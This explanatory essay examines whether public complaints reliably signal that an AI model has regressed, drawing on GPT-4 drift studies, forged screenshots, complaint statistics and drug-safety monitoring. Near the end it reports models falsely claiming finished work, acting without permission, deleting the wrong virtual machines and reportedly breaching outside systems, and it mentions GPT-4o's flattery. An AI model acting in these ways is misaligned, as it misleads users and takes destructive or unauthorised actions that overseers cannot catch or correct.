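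Narayanan and Kapoor also found a serious flaw in the prime-number test. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers (those with smaller factors), the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

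Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to their revised study, and the March version still scored 84%. The June version got only about half of the numbers right because it called 99.7% of them composite. The two teams tested different composites, which probably explains why their results for March seem to conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could probably recognise these easy composites but guessed on harder numbers. If so, GPT-4 had stopped using a modest skill by June, at least with that prompt, and the objection was only partly right about this test.

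The objection also matters less to a user than to a researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can do as much harm as a lost ability, because people build their work around prompts that suit a particular version. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have found the June version broken, even though somebody who copied the code by hand would have found it improved.

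The press was less careful, with Futurism calling the study a "compelling datapoint" against OpenAI's explanation for the complaints. Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues weren't suggesting OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse, and Zou told Scientific American it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The study showed that GPT-4 had changed a lot in three months. But it didn't test the quality of GPT-4's writing, one of the things people were complaining about, and it used the developers' interface rather than ChatGPT.

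### Why an unchanged model can seem worse

Chance alone produces some complaints. Chen and colleagues put 1,506 survey questions to each of two versions of GPT-3.5 twice, at a low temperature. The March version still changed 2.8% of its answers between runs, and the June version changed 7.0%.

Suppose a chatbot fails one task in ten, and a user gives it ten tasks a day. On about 7% of days, at least three of the ten will fail. If 100,000 people use it like this, about 7,000 of them will see that many failures on any given day, even if the model never changes. Those who see them just after an announced update will naturally blame the update.

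People also give a tool harder work as they come to trust it. OpenAI found that Codex sessions had stayed about the same length over several weeks, but users were connecting more outside tools to Codex. OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups. A user who kept adding tools might therefore have got worse results from the same model and mistakenly blamed a change in the model.

Users can also become less satisfied with an unchanged model as its novelty fades. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that people who doubted the rumours about GPT-4 mostly believed that heavier use reveals more of a model's limits. Luck may add to this effect, because someone who adopts a chatbot because its first few answers were, by chance, unusually good will probably find the later ones worse. In the study of votes on unchanged models, people rejected both answers more often as the months went by, which fits either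 explanation.

The fourth influence is other people's posts. In the Codex thread, one user replied "Me too" and another was glad not to be the only one. They may have noticed the problem independently, or reading about it may have led them to see ordinary failures as part of a decline. A hundred such replies are weaker evidence than a hundred independent reports of the same fault. The thread's title also attracted people with different problems, including one who asked whether Codex was down.

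It is hard to say how much each of these four causes contributes to complaints, and none of them rules out a real fault. All four could have explained the complaints about Claude in August 2025, when it had three bugs.

### Forged and misleading screenshots

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to all users of its search engine in the United States. Within a week, people were sharing screenshots of absurd or dangerous answers. In its 30 May post *AI Overviews*, Google said these included "a large number of faked screenshots".

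According to Google, some of the forged screenshots were obvious jokes. Others appeared to show dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, but Google wrote that these answers "never appeared". One screenshot that Quartz described as viral showed an answer telling a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google did not mention this screenshot specifically, but its denial seems to cover it.

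Other strange answers were real. AI Overviews recommended eating rocks because a geology software company had republished a satirical article about it. It also repeated a forum joke about using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google said that practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before those screenshots spread, and that some people seemed to be inventing nonsensical searches to provoke mistakes. The forgeries made the episode confusing, but Google made more than a dozen technical changes after studying the genuine errors.

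Google did not say how many screenshots were fake or show how it had identified them. It could presumably check its own records, which outsiders can't see. The company also had an obvious reason to emphasise forgeries while its new product looked ridiculous. Willison reports in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* having heard that AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot.

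Forging a screenshot takes little skill. Web browsers include developer tools that let anyone change the text of a page on their own screen. The fonts, logo and layout stay the same, so even close inspection may not reveal the change.

A genuine screenshot can mislead as badly as a forged one. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "Whatever I ask next, reply that it is perfectly safe", then asks about leaving a dog in a hot car. A screenshot of only the question and answer is authentic, but it leaves out the instruction that produced the answer. If the product lets users save standing instructions and the user puts the sentence there, even a screenshot of the whole conversation may not show it.

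Some chatbots let users share a link to a conversation, which is better evidence than a screenshot. The text appears on the developer's own site, where the person who posted it can't easily alter it, and readers can usually see the earlier messages too. The link may still leave out saved instructions or the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and it doesn't show how often the chatbot gives that answer.

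### What repeating the test can prove

Google advised people who saw a shocking screenshot to do the search themselves. If strangers get the same answer from their own accounts, the screenshot is very unlikely to be a forgery or the product of hidden instructions. People confirmed Grok's remarks about South Africa this way.

Failing to get the same answer is much weaker evidence, because the developer may already have removed it. Google was taking down some AI Overviews that week and restricting the searches that produced them, so a reader who tried the same search a few days later could easily have mistaken a genuine screenshot for a fake.

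The fault may also be so rare that honest users don't see it and wrongly deny that it exists. Codex's bug, which made it switch languages, affected at most one session in 400. If ten people had each tried one session, there would have been at least a 97% chance that none of them saw it. Even at that highest rate, they would have needed about 1,200 sessions between them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming every session was equally likely to go wrong.

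Reproducing a reported fault does not show that an update caused it. That requires a comparison with the old version. The dispute over GPT-4 made progress because OpenAI had kept the March version available to developers, and because Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore rerun the test and find its flaw. At the time, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

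### Suspicions of bots and paid posts

Even if every screenshot is genuine, somebody could pay for posts or use automated accounts to make a complaint look more common than it is. Sam Altman raised this possibility about posts praising his own product, Codex, on 8 September 2025, a week before the release of GPT-5-Codex. While reading a Reddit thread about Codex, he wrote on X, "I assume it's all fake/bots", but added in the same sentence that he knew Codex was growing strongly and that "the trend here is real".

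*Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) quotes Altman's explanations. He thought that real people had picked up the habits of AI-written prose, that very online people tend to shift their opinions together, that social media sites reward posts that provoke a reaction, and that there were probably some bots. He also wrote that other companies had "astroturfed us", meaning that they had secretly arranged posts that looked like the spontaneous views of ordinary people.

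This last claim is a serious accusation, but Altman named no company and gave no evidence. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Lake asked for comment. Altman's suspicion about the thread was only an impression, and he partly contradicted it.

Some reporters added figures about bots. Dataconomy cited a report by the security company Imperva that more than half of online activity in 2024 was not human, and an estimate by Grok, the chatbot built into X, that X had hundreds of millions of bots. Grok's number is only a guess, and Imperva's figure covers internet traffic in general, so it doesn't show who writes the posts about AI products.

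The style of a post is also poor evidence. Lake describes research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", surged after its release. The research included YouTube videos and podcasts, so people were apparently saying these words aloud. Real complainers also use AI to write, including the engineers behind the 2026 analysis of Claude Code's decline.

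A burst of similar posts doesn't prove deceit. The #keep4o campaigners, for example, coordinated their complaints openly. To prove that a campaign was fake, an investigator would need something like payment records, or account data showing that one operator controlled many supposedly separate users. Social media companies hold much of that data.

The thread that Altman distrusted was in a forum for Claude Code users, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'*. His post about it was probably the one that an angry Claude customer credited with forcing Anthropic to admit Claude's faults, since both involved a Claude forum and dated from the same day. Some of the accounts praising Codex there may have been bots, but Claude's customers had a good reason to try something else that week.

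## How reliable public complaint is as a warning

A surge of honest complaints can still mislead a developer. How seriously to take it depends mainly on how much the number of complaints varies in ordinary weeks and how often updates are faulty.

### A rare fault in numbers

In this example a fault spoils 0.8% of requests, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic initially misrouted in August 2025. The other numbers are invented.

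Suppose a developer tests the model on 1,000 questions, and it normally gets 80% right. The fault spoils about 8 answers, which lowers the score by at most 0.8 points. Chance alone typically moves a score like this by about 1.3 points (the standard error, which is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), so the developer would have no reason to suspect a fault. The test would need about 10,000 questions for a drop of 0.8 points to equal two standard errors.

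Users together run a much bigger test. Suppose a million people each make 10 requests a day, and the fault affects 0.8% of requests. The chance that all 10 of one person's requests avoid the fault is 0.992 to the tenth power, or about 92.3%, so about 77,000 people get at least one bad answer that day. If one in a thousand of them complains publicly, there will be about 77 extra posts.

Suppose the product gets 200 complaints on an ordinary day. If people post independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 200. An extra 77 posts would be 5.4 standard deviations above the usual count, which would almost never happen by chance. Public complaint would therefore have exposed a fault that the developer's test missed.

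But people copy each other. Suppose complaints arrive in batches of 25, each consisting of one original post and 24 repeats. The usual 200 posts are then 8 batches, with a standard deviation of nearly 3 batches, or about 71 posts. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 25 times larger than if people posted independently. The same increase of 77 posts is now only 1.1 standard deviations and would happen by chance on roughly one day in seven.

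This count leaves out any copies of the 77 new posts, which would raise it. Even a much higher count wouldn't prove that many people had encountered the fault, because one user's funny screenshot can attract hundreds of reposts. A developer would do better to count only posts in which people describe their own experience.

Waiting also makes the fault easier to detect. Over two weeks it would produce 1,078 extra posts, about 4 standard deviations even with the copying, provided one day's complaints don't prompt more the next day.

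The routing fault was harder to see than this example suggests because it hit some people repeatedly. If all ten of a person's requests went to the same server, only 8,000 people would encounter the fault, and at one post per thousand people they would write 8 posts. But someone who gets ten bad answers in a row is more likely to complain. If one in a hundred did, there would be 80 posts, about as many as in the example.

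### Why a surge is often a false alarm

Even an obvious surge in complaints may not mean that a regression is likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of weeks contain a regression. Complaints surge in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of the others, perhaps because of an outage, a price rise or a popular joke. Only about 30% of the weeks with a surge would then contain a regression.

| In 1,000 weeks | Complaints surge | No surge | Total |
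|---|---|---|---|
| Real regression | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No regression | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 surges, about 30%, come from a real regression. The other 95 are false alarms, which outnumber the true alarms because weeks without a regression are much more common than weeks with one.

A 30% chance of a real regression is still six times the usual 5%. That is probably enough to justify an investigation, but not enough to justify telling the public that the model has got worse. If the developer had released a large update that week, and such updates go wrong 20% of the time, the same surge would raise the chance to about 67%.

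No developer in the cases above has published rates like these. To estimate them, someone would need a list of updates that failed and updates that didn't, with the complaints that followed each. Drug safety researchers have run a comparable test on side effects.

### Evidence from drug safety

Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, much as a 1,000-question test of an AI model is too small to reveal a rare fault. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals*, a review of research on early warnings, notes that a trial needs 10,000 people to detect a reaction that affects fewer than one in 10,000. Even then, more than a third of trials that size would include nobody who had the reaction.

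Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale, but these reports miss many side effects too. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites an estimate that between 78% and 99% of side effects in France went unreported from 1997 to 2002. Researchers hoped that social media would supply the missing reports.

WEB-RADR, a European project (2014 to 2017), tested this. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) studied 75 drugs using millions of Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015. They used two lists of known problems, one of 200 validated safety signals and one of 62 changes to US drug labels. They then ran the same methods on formal reports from the same period in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side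 effects.

The simplest method counted how often a drug and a side effect appeared together. The others tested whether they appeared together more often than expected. For example, if 3% of posts about one drug mention a rash and 1% of posts about other drugs do, the ratio is 3, and the pair is worth investigating even if the total number of posts is small.

Caster and colleagues judged each method by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real problem above a randomly chosen pair with no known problem. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

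| Measure | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the 200 safety signals | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| AUC on the 62 label changes | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Safety signals found before their official date, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found before their official date, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The social media scores were no better than chance. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad scanning of Twitter and Facebook "performs poorly" and should not replace other safety work. VigiBase did better, but even its best method found only a third of the safety signals early.

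Part of the failure may have come from the software used to analyse the posts, which mostly searched for set words and could easily have missed people who described a side effect in slang. Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, called this approach extremely basic even for its time and argued that it severely weakens the conclusion. They pointed to newer software that recognises side effects much more accurately. Even that software can't determine whether a drug caused the headache someone posts about.

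Golder and colleagues reviewed 60 studies that compared social media with another source. The researchers supported using social media alongside established reporting in 47 of the studies and opposed it in five. However, the review counted these conclusions without grading the quality of the studies, and more than half of the studies looked at ten drugs or fewer. Finding an early warning about a drug already known to have caused trouble is much easier than picking that drug out of 75.

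Golder and colleagues report that nine of the ten studies that measured timing found earlier warnings. This is probably too favourable, since elsewhere in the review they mention three studies that found routine monitoring would not help detect problems earlier. Seven of the nine used health forums or drug review sites, sometimes together with Twitter. People usually visit these forums and review sites to discuss a particular illness or drug. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be Claude Code's issue page on GitHub, which may well be a better place to look for faults than X as a whole.

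WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* also identifies a few subjects on which social media might help, including skin discomfort and elevated mood, which people can notice without a doctor and describe in ordinary words. Chatbot faults such as gibberish or stray Thai characters are similarly easy to notice. The project had more success with an app that let patients and doctors report side effects directly to regulators. Its reports were nearly as good clinically as conventional ones, and some contributed to confirmed safety signals. This result favours tools such as Codex's `/feedback` command over searching the internet for angry posts.

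Drug side effects are only partly comparable to chatbot faults, which should be easier to spot from public posts. A side effect may take months to appear and may look like the illness itself, whereas a bad answer appears within seconds and other people can try the same prompt. A chatbot update may also reach millions of people within a day. WEB-RADR also tested formulas, while in most of the chatbot cases company staff read the posts and could recognise one detailed report among hundreds of vague ones.

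### App reviews and feedback forms

Software companies have long searched what their users write for signs of faults in their products. The evidence on how well this works is also mixed, partly because researchers struggle to establish which reported faults were real.

One method checks the problems found in user complaints against the developer's changelog. *Emerging App Issue Identification via Online Joint Sentiment-Topic Tracing* (2020) tested a program that looks for new problems in app reviews, and counted a finding as correct if it resembled an item in the next version's changelog. This assumes that developers fix urgent problems quickly and list the fixes. Anthropic's changelog for 10 April 2026 omitted the fix for Claude Code's lost reasoning, so a program that found that bug would have been counted as wrong.

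Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of the chatbot app Character.AI to the app version current when each review appeared. Ratings rose and fell between versions, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Common phrases included "bring back old C.AI" and "worse every update".

The study doesn't show that the badly rated versions were faulty. Munira and Manikonda treated a change of more than 0.3 stars as a shock, but that was about the average change between versions, so many ordinary updates would qualify. If each version had 50 reviews and ratings typically varied by 1.5 stars, chance alone would often produce a change that large. Developers can also replace a model on their servers without releasing a new app version, in which case any resulting change in ratings would be attributed to the wrong update.

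The best numbers come from private feedback forms. In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined all 50.4 million messages that users of six WeChat services sent to the company in a year. WeChat is a Chinese messaging platform with over a billion users. Its engineers had recorded 509 faults that users reported, and the researchers sorted these into five grades of severity.

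More serious faults generally attracted more messages, but there were large exceptions. One fault in the most serious grade drew only 321 messages, and one in the second most serious drew 15, while a fault in the least serious grade drew 10,500. A company that prioritized complaints by popularity would have investigated that last fault before the other two.

Negative messages were not consistently more likely than others to describe severe faults, except in the games service. Long messages weren't a reliable sign of severity in most services either.

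Many messages had nothing to do with faults. One person was bored and wanted to chat with strangers, and another wanted a yawning emoji. The study's estimates conflict, so it is unclear how common such messages were. The researchers read 10,000 random messages and judged that about 55% described a fault, while the program they trained classified about 34% of the whole collection that way. The comparison of severity is more reliable because it used the company's records of faults. But it included only faults with at least one user report, so the study can't show how many serious faults nobody reported.

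### Who is heard

People who complain are rarely typical users. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared posts on a patient website with reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, people who posted online were on average about 54, ten years younger than the people in the official reports. Only 2.5% of the online posts about pain described a serious case, compared with 38.2% of the official reports. This gap may be partly because doctors and drug companies have more reason to report serious cases.

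Heavy users are the most obvious group to be overrepresented in complaints about chatbots. They make more requests, so they encounter more faults, and they notice changes that occasional users would miss. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and its model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, many of the complaints concerned usage limits, the highest reasoning setting and workflows that run several agents at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that OpenAI reset usage limits twice in one day. The Decoder thought the vast majority of ChatGPT's nearly one billion users would instead struggle to work out what the new product was for.

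Heavy users also led the complaints after OpenAI's developer conference that autumn. *Tibo承诺“连续28天发布或重置”，OpenAI遭遇信任危机* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that they were unhappy about smaller quotas and slow models. One user found the new GPT-6.1 Sol slow at real work despite its good figures on paper. These complaints may be accurate, but they don't show whether the model got worse for occasional users.

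Developers are also more likely to get an engineer's attention because they can supply logs, as Vanik and Laurenzo did, even when someone who only uses a chatbot to draft letters has a worse problem.

Companies that relied on people whose earlier reports had proved useful could miss most of the users who report severe faults. Jiang and colleagues looked at 80 WeChat users who had apparently reported a severe fault and had sent at least one other message that year. Only nine of them had reported another severe fault.

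There is less evidence about language. Posts in English are presumably the easiest for American companies and reporters to read, and much of the research on complaints uses only English posts. The #keep4o campaign crossed languages, but it had a hashtag and a simple demand. A fault in a single language is harder to notice. In the invented example above, suppose an update ruined every answer in a language that 20,000 of the million users speak. At one post per thousand affected people, there would be only 20 complaints, and a search in English would miss them all.

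The size of the account probably matters too, because more people see posts from large accounts. None of these studies measured how often the same screenshot reaches a developer when it comes from an account with a hundred followers instead of a million. The Apple Card complaint suggests that famous supporters can get a quick official response even when the accusation doesn't hold up.

### Faults that users enjoy, miss or never meet

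Some faults produce few complaints even when they affect many people. In OpenAI's A/B test, people enjoyed the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o enough to prefer that version. If complaints are no more likely to surge after such a fault than in an ordinary week, the developer can't learn anything about the fault from whether they surge.

Users also miss errors they don't know enough to recognise. The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna made ChatGPT's free answers about 12% shorter, which many people could notice, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that its health answers got worse. Infobae reported that the model's score on OpenAI's harder health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100, and its score on mental health conversations from 51.73 to 48.68. The new version's mental health score had a standard error of about 0.97 points, so if the old score was equally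 uncertain, the drop was about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. OpenAI's tests were better than public complaint at finding this fault.

A month before releasing that update, OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed the model had become worse in two areas. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

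If OpenAI had relied on public complaint to detect problems with the model whose launch it cancelled, it might have heard praise first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", according to Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns*. People have complained loudly about lazy models since at least 2023, and a model that does more work and asks fewer questions seems to fix that problem. If it falsely reports that it has finished a job, the user may not find out for weeks.

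Outsiders know about this decision because OpenAI discussed it with a newspaper, but they can't tell how many similar faults its tests have missed.

Internal checks can also be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until August. Business Today lists Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, among several government bodies whose systems an OpenAI agent reportedly breached. It dates the breaches to the week before its article, but that was probably when they became public. OpenAI apologised for how it had responded and promised a practical way for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents.

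No customer was likely to complain about this, since the agent was not giving anyone a bad answer. The portal's operators were best placed to notice, but they would have had to recognise the visitor as an AI agent and work out whose it was. The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was similar in this respect. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

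### Who noticed first in 2026

From May to November 2026, users seem to have been first in some of the reported cases and developers in others.

| When | What went wrong | Who seems to have noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| July | ChatGPT Work confused people, and GPT-5.6 Sol used up their limits quickly | Users; OpenAI conceded problems after about a day of reading feedback and usage data |
| July | Two people reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data | OpenAI had already documented a comparable case |
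| August | GPT-5.6 Terra gave malformed answers for about ten hours | Unclear |
| August | Grok gave nonsensical answers | Users, while xAI still listed its services as operational |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest and overstepped its permissions | OpenAI, before release |
| Early October | Heavy users complained about OpenAI's quotas and slow models | Users, though OpenAI may have intended the quotas |
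| Late October | GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors | OpenAI, before release |
| November | ChatGPT's merged modes seemed to have lost their personality | Users in a limited release |

The deletion reports show how hard it can be to establish who noticed a fault first. OpenAI employee Eric Provencher wrote that he had "never seen anything like this occur". Yet the system card, OpenAI's own technical report on the model, already described a test in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines and the model, unable to find those names, substituted others. Somebody at OpenAI had therefore seen a similar fault before the two customers reported theirs, though Provencher apparently didn't know. The customers' reports were still important because they suggested that the problem could happen outside a test.

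These cases can't show how often users notice a faulty update before its developers do, because they are the ones that reached the news. Journalists readily cover a public outcry but rarely report a fault that engineers fixed before release, so the list may exaggerate users' role. It also leaves out any faults that nobody has noticed yet.
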